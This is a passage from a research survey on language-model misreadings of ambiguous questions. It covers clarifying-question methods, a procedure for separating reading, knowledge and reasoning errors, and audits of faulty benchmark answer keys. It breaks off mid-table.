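Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages made answers more accurate but clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions on 2.4% of ambiguous questions with the passages, down from 4.9% without them. GPT-4o judged 62.4% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous with the passages, down from 80.3% without them. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, instead of using them to find other readings.

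Needless clarifying questions take up the asker's time. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that responds to "Where is the Colosseum?" by asking whether the person wants the city or the country. Zhang and Choi limit such interruptions by letting a system ask for clarification on only a fixed share of questions. To choose which ones, their method, Intent-Sim, has a model write a clarifying question and sample ten possible replies, then measures how much the replies differ. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", four out of five simulated replies meant awards won and one meant nominations. This modest difference makes the system more likely to ask, although few real askers would mean nominations. The simulated replies reflect the model's predictions about askers, because the model generates them.

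With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, asking for clarification on the 10% of questions that Intent-Sim ranked highest gave 17% of the improvement from asking about all of them, and asking about 30% gave 49%. Semantic entropy did equally well. With a small Llama 2 model, Intent-Sim did worse than choosing questions at random. Zhang and Choi wrote the clarifying questions with access to the annotated readings, so a system that had to find the readings itself would probably gain less. They found that fewer than half of the examples benefited from clarification.

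Tang and colleagues had models choose between answering, asking and declining to answer. Prompting a model to ask when it had more than one valid answer did little better than a general instruction to ask when a question was too ambiguous. Counting the answers CircleClar recovered worked better in most settings. It therefore seems better to find the alternative answers before deciding whether to ask than to rely on a model's immediate judgement of whether any exist.

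The wording of the clarifying question matters too. In one of Saparina and Lapata's examples, a passage describes several states that ruled Silesia, and someone asks, "What other state ruled it?" If the model asks whether they mean the 9th century, an answer of "no" still leaves two possible states. Someone who hasn't read the passage may not know which century to name. A short list of interpretations to choose from avoids both problems.

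Saparina and Lapata also compared their lists with a system that asked open-ended clarifying questions. They used a larger model to simulate every reply a user might give and collected the resulting answers. Even when given the trained model's interpretations, this system found every correct answer on 55.3% of ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions, compared with 61.0% for the lists alone. On Ambrosia, the figures were 63.4% and 74.1%. This measure favours lists because it rewards covering every reading. A real user needs only the answer to the reading they meant, and the experiment didn't measure how often a single reply would have produced it.

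## How to separate reading errors from knowledge and reasoning errors

Measurements of shared errors set an upper limit on how often models share a misreading. To count shared misreadings, an evaluator has to find out why each answer was wrong. A model makes a reading error when it misunderstands the question, a knowledge error when it lacks a fact it needs, and a reasoning error when it understands the question and has the right facts but draws a faulty inference. Researchers have often sorted models' mistakes into categories like these, but they disagree about where misreadings belong, so evaluators can't simply add up or compare their figures.

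### Where published error analyses put misreadings

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classified the mistakes of three OpenAI models on mock exams for financial analysts. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) did the same for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems from school to early university level. *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) examined a small model's mistakes on practice questions for US ambulance crews. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to insert one mistake into each of a set of solutions to questions about images, then tested whether other models could name the type of mistake.

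| Source | Mistakes classified | Category that includes misreadings | Size of that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 765 wrong answers | Reasoning errors | 30% of errors |
| Yoshida and colleagues | 583 wrong answers | Problem-understanding errors | 29% of labels |
| Ge and colleagues | 50 wrong answers | Question misinterpretation | 15.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,997 inserted mistakes | Question comprehension errors | 12.4% |

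The two shares are both near 30% only by coincidence. Yao and colleagues call a mistake a reasoning error if the model had the right knowledge but misinterpreted the question, made a wrong deduction or invented information. They took this definition from an earlier study of the same kind of exam. They don't report how many of their 228 reasoning errors were misinterpretations.

They also argue that simpler wording is unlikely to help, because the questions the models got wrong were about as readable as the ones they got right. But the readability score depends only on sentence and word length, so the snake question would score as easy to read even though it is ambiguous.

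Yoshida and colleagues give problem understanding its own category, with 185 labels. Of these, 69 are for misreading figures, tables and graphs. Llama-3.3-70B accepts only text, so it has to work out a figure from the code that draws it, which is a different difficulty from understanding a question. The other labels are for ignoring a condition in the problem (53), adding one (31) or misinterpreting one (32). Misreadings make up 5% of all labels if only misinterpreted conditions count, 18% if all three condition errors count, and 29% if the whole category counts.

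An ignored condition is hard to classify as a reading error or a reasoning error. In one problem, a friend has at least 200 eggs, and one egg is left over whether the friend packs them in twelves or in thirteens. The smallest possible number is 313, but the model answered 157. It would give that answer whether it missed the words "at least 200" when it read the problem or read them and lost track of them during the calculation.

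Similar mistakes can get different labels even within one paper. For *Error Reflection Prompting*, Li, Yraola and colleagues (2025) wrote example mistakes to include in prompts. In one, labeled "misinterpretation", Shawn has five toys and gets two each from his mother and father, and the wrong answer is 7. In another, labeled "missed step", a server room has nine computers and gains five more each day from Monday to Thursday, and the wrong answer is 14. Both answers count a repeated quantity only once. The paper's categories for mathematics include misinterpretation, but its categories for commonsense questions don't, so an annotator would have to label a misread commonsense question as something else.

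*Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) has the opposite problem. Its many labels include "Misunderstanding of problem requirements", "Misinterpretation of what the problem is asking for" and several kinds of misinterpreted condition, so two annotators could easily label the same error differently. It does have a separate label for ambiguous problem parameters, so an annotator can attribute a mistake to the question instead of the model.

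Ge and colleagues had no such label, and their one published example of misinterpretation may have belonged under it. The question was "what is the age cutoff for using an AED on a patient?" An AED (automated external defibrillator) is a device that restarts the heart with an electric shock. The options were 1, 5, 18 and 25 years. The answer key gives 1, the minimum age of the patient, but the model took the question to be about the minimum age of the person operating the device and chose 18. The words "on a patient" favour the key's reading without ruling out the other, and 18 and 25 make more sense as ages for an operator. The model may have misread a clear question or picked the less common reading of an ambiguous one.

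The 15.3% figure is also rough. The percentages Ge and colleagues report are consistent with 59 labels on 50 errors, so some errors apparently had two labels. Nine of those labels would be for misinterpretation. If each of the nine was on a different error, misinterpretation affected 18% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 31%.

The most careful treatment of misreadings is in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026). Scientists asked an older open-weight model questions about their own papers and judged the answers themselves, so they knew which reading of each question they had intended. One asked how a team had reconciled differences between real and simulated data, meaning how it had converted the data so that they could be compared. The model instead explained how to make the simulation more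 realistic.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this "misinterpretation" and distinguish it from "redirection", in which the model answers a related question instead. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and got a mostly true account of their properties and uses. The researchers don't count a reasonable alternative reading as an error. Eight of the ten scientists in the second part of the study pointed out misinterpretations before seeing the list of error types. That shows the problem is easy for an asker to notice, but the study doesn't report what share of the answers had it.

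### Newman's interviews with schoolchildren

Teachers faced the same problem long before language models. In the mid-1970s M. Anne Newman, an Australian language educator, developed a way to find out why pupils got written mathematics questions wrong. As Ellerton and Clements (1996) describe it, a pupil has to go through five stages in a fixed order:

1. Reading: decode the words and symbols.
2. Comprehension: understand what the question asks.
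3. Transformation: choose the mathematics that will answer it.
4. Process skills: carry out the calculation.
5. Encoding: write the answer in an acceptable form.

Newman put errors with unknown causes in a separate category called "Careless". In *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks*, Clements reports that comprehension, transformation, process skills and carelessness accounted for a large proportion of errors among pupils in grades 5 to 7 in Victoria.

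White's *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis* describes how teachers use the method in an interview with five prompts, one for each stage. The pupil tries the question again, and the error belongs to the first stage that fails. A pupil who misunderstands the question might also be unable to do the calculation, but the interview ends before testing that. According to White, Casey changed the procedure in a 1978 study so that when a pupil misunderstood a question, the interviewer explained it and continued. A single question could then reveal several errors.

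*SMART* (2025) applies the idea to language models, with separate tests of whether a model can extract the key information from a problem, turn it into symbols and do the arithmetic. These tests measure a model's abilities, but they don't explain a particular wrong answer, because a model that can usually extract the key information may still have misread that question. Casey's method is more useful for explaining a particular error, since it changes one thing about a question the pupil has already got wrong and checks whether the error goes away.

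### A test procedure

The procedure below combines parts of these studies with Min and colleagues' disambiguated rewrites. None of the studies included all of the steps, so nobody has measured how reliable the whole procedure is.

1. Draw a random sample of answers that the key marks wrong.
2. Ask at least two people who have seen neither the key nor the model's answer to write down what each question asks, along with any other reading they find reasonable.
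3. Work out the correct answer under each reading. Check whether the model's answer is correct under any of them, and whether the key's is.
4. Give the model a disambiguated rewrite that states the key's reading. Separately, give it a paraphrase that changes the wording by about as much but resolves nothing.
5. Repeat both versions with the necessary facts added to the prompt.

Steps 4 and 5 form a two-by-two design, in which the evaluator varies the wording and the facts independently. Each of the four versions needs a new conversation. Each also needs several runs, because a model can get a question right once by luck. The evaluator should decide in advance how many correct answers count as getting a version right, such as eight out of ten.

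Suppose a model answers "Sterling Holloway" to the snake question and the answer key lists "Scarlett Johansson". The readers list the 1967 and 2016 films as possible readings, and the model's answer is correct for the 1967 film. The rewrite adds "in the 2016 film". The paraphrase could be "Which actor provided the snake's voice in *The Jungle Book*?" The facts should be the cast lists of both films in the same format, because the 2016 cast list alone would also reveal the intended reading.

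The paraphrase is needed because almost any change to a prompt fixes some errors. Yoshida and colleagues tested a prompt that listed specific checks, such as whether the model had used every condition in the problem. On 4,300 problems, it reduced Qwen3-32B's average number of errors from 692 to 443. A control prompt that only told the model to pay particular attention reduced the average to 596. So about 38% of the improvement could have come from a general reminder, although the results with the original prompt varied widely between runs. With another model, Gemma 2 27B, the same reminder slightly increased the number of errors.

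Yao and colleagues have already tried adding facts. When they gave passages from the official course material to OpenAI's o1, its accuracy on the most advanced exam rose from 79.1% to 87.7%. They still labelled 19 of the 27 remaining errors as knowledge errors. A search program chose the passages, so it may have missed the relevant ones. To test for a knowledge error, the evaluator should supply the exact fact rather than rely on a search.

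#### Reading the results

The table gives a diagnosis for each pattern of results. The last column is an invented example with 100 errors.

| Paraphrase | Rewrite | Paraphrase and facts | Rewrite and facts | Diagnosis | Errors (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Unstable answer, no cause assigned | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Reading error | 23 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Knowledge error | 18 |
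| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Reading or knowledge error, undecided | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Both a reading and a knowledge error | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning error, faulty key or faulty rewrite | 38 |

The evaluator should do more runs if any other pattern appears, such as a right answer to the rewritten question that becomes wrong once the model has the facts. If the pattern persists, the evaluator should leave the error unclassified.

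The readers' notes from step 2 show where a reading error came from. If the readers found both the key's reading and the model's, the question is ambiguous. If they found only the key's, the model misread a clear question. If they found only the model's, the key depends on an unusual reading, and the model may not have made an error.

The last row needs an expert to work through the rewrite without seeing the key. If the expert reaches the key's answer from the same facts, the model probably made a reasoning error. If not, the key or the rewrite is probably at fault. Yoshida and colleagues found that 15 of the 583 answers marked wrong were correct or had a faulty key, so even a well-known benchmark needs this check.

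#### The invented example

In the example, the model answers the paraphrase correctly for 8 of the 100 errors and the rewrite correctly for 35. The evaluator therefore attributes the difference, 27 errors, to reading. Without the paraphrase control, the estimate would have been 35.

The numbers are tidy because every error that the paraphrase fixes is one that the rewrite also fixes. In practice, the rewrite might fix 30 errors that the paraphrase doesn't, while the paraphrase fixes 3 that the rewrite doesn't. The net is still 27, but it is less certain. If $b$ errors go away only with the rewrite and $c$ only with the paraphrase, the estimated share of reading errors in a sample of $n$ and its standard error are

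$$\hat{r} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 36% for $b = 27$ and $c = 0$, and about 17% to 37% for $b = 30$ and $c = 3$. A sample of 100 errors can therefore show that misreadings are common, but it can't reliably show that one model misreads questions slightly more often than another.

The figure of 27 consists of the 23 clear reading errors and the 4 undecided ones. It also leaves out nine errors that involve a misreading but have another cause too, because they go away only when the model has both the rewrite and the facts. A misreading therefore played a part in at least 32 of the errors and possibly 36.

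The evaluator has to keep the results for each question, because totals alone can't separate errors that need both changes from errors that either change alone would fix. The model answers 8 questions correctly with the paraphrase, 35 with the rewrite, 30 with the paraphrase and facts, and 62 with the rewrite and facts. The number of errors that need both changes minus the number that either change alone would fix is 62 − 35 − 30 + 8 = 5. The two counts could be 9 and 4, or 5 and 0.

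### Rewrites that give away the answer

A rewrite can fix an error by revealing the answer instead of clarifying the question. In the car wash question, adding that the car has to be at the car wash nearly gives away the answer, which is to drive. The problem is worst when the original question is already clear, because the rewrite can only repeat or emphasise information the model should already have used.

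Multiple-choice options make leaks harder to notice. If a rewrite of the defibrillator question specifies that the minimum age is the patient's, the options 18 and 25 become implausible. A model with no knowledge of the guidelines could then guess between 1 and 5 and be right half the time. Removing the options from both the rewrite and the paraphrase would prevent this.

A good check is to add a second rewrite that states the model's apparent reading. For the defibrillator question, this rewrite would be about the operator's minimum age. If the model answers 1 when asked about the patient and 18 when asked about the operator, it has an answer for each reading and is responding to the difference in meaning. If it answers 1 both times, something else about the new wording probably changed its answer. For the snake question, the two rewrites should produce Scarlett Johansson and Sterling Holloway.

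It also helps if whoever rewrites the question hasn't seen the key. The readers in step 2 can write one version for each reading they found, and the evaluator can then pick the one that matches the key. If none matches, someone who has seen the key has to write it, and the evaluator should mark that result as less certain.

The reverse problem arises when the evaluator looks for a reading that would make the model's answer correct, because with enough effort someone can invent one for almost any answer. But readers do overlook real alternatives, as Min and colleagues found, so the evaluator shouldn't dismiss a reading just because the first group missed it. A fairer test is to show the new reading to different people, mixed with other possible readings, and ask which ones are reasonable without telling them which one the model used.

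### Errors with more than one cause

Some misreadings happen because the model lacks background knowledge. A scientist in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", a technical term for normal use. The system works only in a crash, and the scientist complained that the model didn't recognise that a crash can't be part of nominal operation.

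The two-by-two design can't separate the causes in such a case. Telling the model that a crash isn't part of nominal operation both supplies a fact and clarifies the question, so the error goes in the undecided row. That is reasonable, since either better knowledge of engineering or a clearer question would have prevented the mistake.

Adding facts to a question can also unintentionally change how a model reads it. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, some models pointed out the ambiguity when they were given labelled figures for both plans, and a cast list for each film could have the same effect on the snake question. If the answer then improved, the evaluator might conclude that the model hadn't known the facts. Asking about each film separately, in a new conversation, would show whether the model knew them.

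Studies differ in how they handle errors with more than one cause. Martin-Boyle and colleagues apply every label that fits. Yoshida and colleagues' counts add up to 634 labels for 583 problems, so some problems have more than one. Shi and colleagues discarded any mistake that could plausibly fit several categories. This suited their test of whether models can recognise a clear example of each type, but it makes the categories look more distinct than they are in ordinary use. An evaluator who wants to estimate how common misreadings are should keep the mixed cases and report the share of errors that involve a misreading, not just the share of labels.

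### Why the model's explanation is not enough

Most of these studies used the model's written reasoning to decide why it was wrong. This is quick, and the wrong reading sometimes appears plainly in the text, as it apparently did for the defibrillator question. But written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produced the answer, because it can leave out the influences that determined it, as Turpin and colleagues (2023, cited by Li, Yraola and colleagues) showed.

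Yao and colleagues found that 55 of GPT-4o's 185 errors in the easiest exams had a correct explanation but a wrong choice. The researchers prompted the models to give a choice first and then an explanation of up to 100 words. GPT-4o was the only one of the three models without a separate reasoning stage before its reply, so it may have written its choice before working out the answer. The explanations for those 55 questions give no evidence of why it chose wrongly.

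An evaluator could instead ask the model what it thinks the question means, as an interviewer would ask a pupil. But asking before the model answers may change the answer, as it did in Jo's car wash tests. If the evaluator asks afterwards, the model may describe a reading that fits the answer it already gave. The model's explanations can therefore suggest readings to test in step 3, but the diagnosis should depend on how its answers change in steps 4 and 5.

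### How far annotators agree

If the readers in step 2 write down different readings, the question may be ambiguous, and the evaluator should record the difference without asking them to settle on one. If two annotators assign different causes to the same results, the categories or instructions need to be revised.

Raw agreement makes annotators look more consistent than they are, because they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance,

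$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two annotators each label 27 of 100 errors as reading errors and agree on 86 of the 100. Since most errors aren't reading errors, they would agree on about 61 by chance, and kappa is 0.64. They agree on the "reading" label for only 20 errors.

Shi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 in a pilot with 300 of their examples and 97% agreement in their third round of checking. Every example in that third round had already passed the first two. Both figures come from a dataset built to have one clear mistake in each example, and agreement on naturally occurring errors would probably be lower. Yoshida and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed.

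Language models can't yet safely replace the annotators. The best of the 12 models that Shi and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, identified the type of mistake 67% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for human experts. Li, Yraola and colleagues used the much older GPT-4 to label errors. Newer models may do better than either, but a model that grades its own misreading may well misread the question the same way again. The procedure requires fewer of these judgements because most rows of the decision table depend only on whether an answer matches the key.

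### Six unanimous failures in *LLMs as a Jury*

Liu also inspected the six GPQA questions on which all four models in the panel gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Three were chemistry questions and three were physics questions.

| Question | Models' answer | Key | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| pH during a titration | pH 4.26 at 25% and 8.52 at equivalence | 4.26; 8.52 | Grading error |
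| Physics question with several correct choices | 1, 2, and 4 | 1, 2, 4 | Grading error |
| Enthalpy of formation | 1900 kJ/mol | 11.44 kJ/g | Undecided: reading or key |
| Absorption line from 2.1 billion parsecs away | Based on the 21 cm hydrogen line | Cold atomic interstellar medium | Undecided |
| Revolutions in a synchrocyclotron, a particle accelerator | 2500 | 3536 | Undecided |
| Product of a fluorination reaction | The right compound, without its stereochemistry | The compound with its stereochemistry | Undecided |

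Liu diagnosed the two grading errors. Liu considers the other four errors genuine and attributes each to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models share, which could fit either a shared misreading or a shared gap in knowledge. Liu doesn't quote the questions in full, so nobody can complete step 2 from the paper alone, but the answers rule out some possibilities.

The enthalpy case is the closest to a reading error. The models gave the energy per mole, and the key gives it per gram. Dividing 1900 by 11.44 gives 166, so the two values agree if the compound's molar mass is 166 grams per mole. The models evidently got the chemistry and the calculation right. If the question asked for the energy per gram, all four misread it or overlooked the unit. If it didn't specify a unit, their answer was correct and the key was too narrow. Rewriting the question to ask for kilojoules per gram would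 test whether the models can do the conversion, which they very likely can. Whether the question required that conversion can only be determined from its original wording.

For the absorption line, the models' starting point seems to be correct. A photon from the 21 cm line of hydrogen has an energy of about 5.9 millionths of an electronvolt, and the expansion of the universe would reduce that to roughly the 3.9 in the question over such a distance. 21 cm absorption also comes mainly from cold atomic hydrogen. The models may have named the line or the element when the question asked about the type of gas, which would be a misreading or just a less specific answer. Or they may have named the wrong type of gas, which would be a knowledge error. Liu reports only that they "answer accordingly", so we can't tell which of these happened.

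The synchrocyclotron answers differ by a factor of 1.414, the square root of 2. That factor would appear if each particle crossed the accelerating gap 45 degrees away from the voltage's peak and so gained less energy each time. If the question stated this condition and the models ignored it, they made a reading error like the one about the eggs. If they had to infer it from knowledge of how such machines work, they made a knowledge error. They may also have noticed the angle and used it incorrectly. Liu describes the cause as a "shared modeling assumption", which fits all three explanations. The two-by-two design would be especially useful here because a rewrite could state the condition and a separately supplied fact could explain its effect on the energy.

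In the fluorination question, the models found the right compound but left out the labels that describe its arrangement in space. If the question asked only for "the product", a chemist might reasonably leave out those labels too. If it asked for the stereochemistry, the models either overlooked the request or couldn't work out the arrangement. Asking for the stereochemistry explicitly would show which, because a model that had only overlooked the request should then get it right.

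It is also unclear whether the models saw answer options. Liu writes that the software graded GPQA by matching the letter of the chosen option, but the six examples look like free-form answers, and differences in punctuation wouldn't matter if the models had chosen a letter. If the enthalpy question came with options and only one was correct in any unit, the options would have shown the models what the key required.

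Removing the two grading errors lowers the upper limit on unanimous misreadings in GPQA from 6 of the 198 questions (3.0%) to 4 (2.0%). The true number could be as low as zero. Running the four remaining questions through steps 4 and 5, with four models and ten runs of each version, would take 640 requests.

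## When the answer key assumes one reading of an ambiguous question

Some answers are marked wrong because the benchmark is faulty, as when a key lists only Scarlett Johansson for the snake question. Researchers who have rechecked popular benchmarks keep finding questions like this, as well as keys that are wrong. The percentages of faulty questions they report aren't directly comparable, because they use different definitions of a fault and different methods of choosing questions to check.

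### How the definition of ambiguity changes the count

Rosales and Miret report that 33% of BoolQ questions are ambiguous, a figure that apparently comes from about ten questions, since their appendix lists a sample of 30. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 51%. They called a question ambiguous if it had more than one likely interpretation, whether or not the answers differed. For "does the size of a rain gauge matter", GPT-3.5 wrote interpretations about measurement accuracy, gauge design and environmental study, and "yes" is a reasonable answer to all three.

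Rosales and Miret then answered the interpretations themselves. Every BoolQ interpretation they considered valid had the same answer as the key, so they found no BoolQ questions with the conflicting answers that Lee and colleagues require for ambiguity. In StrategyQA, about a third of the valid interpretations had a different answer from the key. The check covered only three interpretations per question, all written by GPT-3.5, so it may have missed others that conflict.

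The definition matters just as much for AmbigNQ, the question set Min and colleagues built for AmbigQA. Lee and colleagues sampled 2,000 of these questions, set aside 321 whose answers change over time, and reviewed the other 1,679. They relabelled 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way, which left 414 ambiguous questions. This implies that 605 were originally labelled ambiguous and that about a third of those labels were reversed. Most of the changes reflect a stricter definition, but the original annotation had missed a competing reading in the 15 questions relabelled as ambiguous. Lee and colleagues also corrected wrong or outdated answers to 73 questions and added missing answers to 56.

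Even a question that everyone agrees is ambiguous can have a poor list of readings. Tang and colleagues compared CircleClar with other methods on AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 questions. They selected 96 from AmbigQA, repaired them, and wrote the other four. The table shows some of the repairs.

| Question | Original annotation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | One rewrite had three women as its answer | Split into one rewrite for each woman |
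| When did "The Haves and the Have Nots" start? | Included the dates of individual episodes | Kept only the television series and the stage play |
| Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Six rewrites, but only two different answers | Merged into two readings |
| When was the first "Texas Chainsaw Massacre" movie made? | Filmed in July 1974 | Filmed in July and August 1973 |

Tang and colleagues don't report how many of the 96 questions needed repairs. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar's F1 score was 74.1 on this set and 46.6 on 1,000 questions with the original annotations. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to annotation errors, though selecting clearer cases of ambiguity for the smaller set probably contributed too.

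Some audits look only at a system's errors. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a model's internal activations to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They inspected 100 wrong predictions and found that the benchmark's label was wrong in 26. The 100 included 25 questions from Natural Questions labelled unanswerable, and 11 of those labels were wrong. Other researchers had made these examples by replacing the passage containing the answer with a similar one from the same article, and the replacement may sometimes have contained the answer too.

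The 26% is a share of errors, so the share of all labels that are wrong is much smaller. Lavi and colleagues' scores suggest that their predictions were wrong about 17% of the time, so about 4% of all labels would be wrong (26% of 17%). This estimate is rough because it leaves out wrong labels that the system happened to match.

### What larger audits found

Four larger audits cover benchmarks that evaluators use to compare general-purpose models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) checked a multiple-choice test with questions in 57 subjects. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised parts of 15 older benchmarks into "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai,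 Wang and colleagues, 2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions.

| Audit | How the auditors found faults | Result | Treatment of unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | 14 experts checked 100 questions per subject | An estimated 6.49% of MMLU is faulty | Labelled by type of fault |
| Vendrow and colleagues | Inspected questions that at least one model missed | In 14 text benchmarks, 310 of 3,062 questions badly written and 26 with a wrong key | Removed |
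| Haas and colleagues | Compared web sources and answers from models with search | 101 of 1,218 questions removed as ambiguous, or because sources disagreed | Removed |
| Zhai and colleagues | Experts reviewed every question, with models' answers as further evidence | 668 sound, 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain | Repaired if possible, otherwise kept in a separate set |

"Badly written" covers more than ambiguity. Of Vendrow and colleagues' 310 questions, 193 came from three reading-comprehension benchmarks, largely because those questions had too many acceptable answers to list. Many of these would be unambiguous under Lee and colleagues' definition, because the acceptable answers don't conflict. Similarly, the figures for Humanity's Last Exam don't mean that 73% of its keys were wrong, because Zhai and colleagues put a question in the uncertain set if, for example, experts disagreed or nobody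 available had the right expertise.

Gema and colleagues' experts first judged whether the question and the options were clear, then checked whether exactly one option was correct and whether the key listed it. This order keeps an unclear question from being recorded as a wrong key just because the expert read it differently. They found missing context especially hard to catch. MMLU's law questions, for instance, are based on US law but don't state this, so an expert who also assumes US law will see nothing wrong.

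Vendrow and colleagues' method needs less expert time, but it misses ambiguous questions that every model reads the way the key does. If the key for the snake question listed Sterling Holloway, from the 1967 film, and every model gave the same answer, no model would be marked wrong and nobody would inspect the question. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their counts as lower limits.

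Gema and colleagues' results may include an example of this. Models matched the key on faulty law questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answers. The models may instead have answered under US law, which the question writers had assumed.

### Preventing, removing and repairing unclear questions

Question writers can prevent some ambiguity. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test whose questions concern facts that don't change or a stated time, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" This rule prevents confusion about dates, but the snake question would still need to name a film. An example in Haas and colleagues' grading instructions asks in which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* Derek and Meredith "get legally married". The word "legally" rules out the informal wedding that made the original search ambiguous.

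Requiring each question to have a single answer doesn't guarantee clear questions. The original SimpleQA had this rule, according to *HalluLens* (2025), yet Haas and colleagues still removed 101 questions at the stage shown in the table. That was 8.3% of the questions they had left, but it isn't an estimate for the original 4,326, because when choosing among similar questions in earlier steps, they had favoured ones that three leading models all got wrong. This also tends to select faulty questions, since a wrong key makes a question look difficult.

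Haas and colleagues kept many questions with numerical answers and widened the range of answers accepted as correct. For example, the key gives the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour as 105 km, and the grader now accepts anything from 103 to 107 km. A range works when sources differ slightly about the same quantity, but it can't cover two readings with very different answers, such as the 21 and 256 levels of Pac-Man.

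Repairing a question preserves more of the benchmark but requires someone to decide what the question was meant to test. Zhai and colleagues had two teams of experts propose corrections independently, and a third group chose between these or combined them, changing as little as possible. They made no repair that would have changed a question's purpose. They published the 689 uncertain questions, noting why each was uncertain and what expertise was needed to resolve it, so other researchers can return to them.

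Repairs raised the accuracy of the eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested by 7 to 10 percentage points on average over the whole benchmark, and by 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty statement or key. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the benchmark. Some questions may also have become easier, because a repair can supply a missing condition. Models' answers helped the experts find faults and draft corrections, so some repairs may favour readings that the models share.

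The evidence that faulty questions change rankings is weaker. Gema and colleagues found faults in 57% of the virology questions they checked, and removing the faulty questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to first. But only about 43 questions remained. On those, the ten models compared scored between 86% and 93%, a difference of three questions, and four tied for first.

Faulty questions can't explain another of the auditors' comparisons, in which GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when they counted only sound questions. A model that misses 9% of the full set can miss 57% of the remaining questions only if the auditors remove at least 84% of the set, and even virology lost only 57% of its questions. The 91% came from a public leaderboard, so the two scores probably differ in how the test was run or how the answers were extracted.

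### When every model contradicts the key

An auditor with time to inspect only some of a benchmark's questions could reasonably start with those where every model gives the same answer and the key gives another. The key may be wrong, or it may be correct for a different reading. The models may also share a mistake, such as a false belief or a misreading of a clear question.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, 5% have a defective key, one that is wrong or omits the answer to a reasonable reading. The models unanimously contradict 60% of the defective keys and 2% of the sound ones.

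| | Defective key | Sound key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unanimously contradict the key | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Any other result | 20 | 931 | 951 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The chance that a key is defective, given that the models unanimously contradict it, is 30 out of 49, or about 61%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of defective keys, and $d$ and $s$ are the rates of unanimous contradiction for defective and sound keys,

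$$\Pr(\text{defective} \mid \text{contradiction}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + s\,(1-\pi)}$$

When the models unanimously contradict the key, the probability rises from 5% to 61%, so these 49 questions are worth inspecting. But if the auditor replaced the key with the models' answer in all 49, 19 sound questions would get a wrong key.

The result depends heavily on $s$, the rate at which the models share mistakes on sound questions. If $s$ were 10% instead of 2%, the models would contradict 95 sound keys, and a contradicted key would have only a 24% chance of being defective. Liu's four models unanimously contradicted the key on 0% to 14.3% of questions, depending on the benchmark, so an auditor can't assume that $s$ is low.

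Vendrow and colleagues expected models to disagree with the key when the key is wrong, and with one another when the question is badly written. This doesn't hold when the models share a reading of an ambiguous question. If the key for the snake question lists Johansson and every model answers Holloway, the question looks like one with a wrong key. If an auditor then "corrects" the key to Holloway, every model will agree with it, and the next audit based on models' errors will miss the question.

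Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and faults in the question or key, so confidence could help an auditor decide what to inspect first. But it doesn't show whether a model read the question as intended, because a model can be just as confident in an answer to an unintended reading.

It is safer for reviewers to list the reasonable readings and then judge both answers without knowing which one came from the key, as in the test procedure from the previous section. If each answer is correct under a different reading, the benchmark needs a clearer question or a key that accepts both answers. If only the key's answer is correct, the models made the error.

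The auditor should also inspect some questions where the models didn't contradict the key. In the example, 20 defective keys remain among the other 951 questions, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two. That is too few to estimate precisely how many remain, but enough to show that the first search missed some.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with Gema and colleagues' on 100 mathematics questions that both groups had checked. The two sets of corrections differed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

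### Three ways to score the same answers

Once auditors have found the ambiguous questions, an evaluator has to decide how to score them. In an invented set of 200 questions, 30 are ambiguous. A model matches the key on 140 clear questions and 12 ambiguous ones. On another 14 ambiguous questions, its answer is correct under a different reasonable reading, and on the last four it is wrong under every reading.

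| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | What it rewards | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
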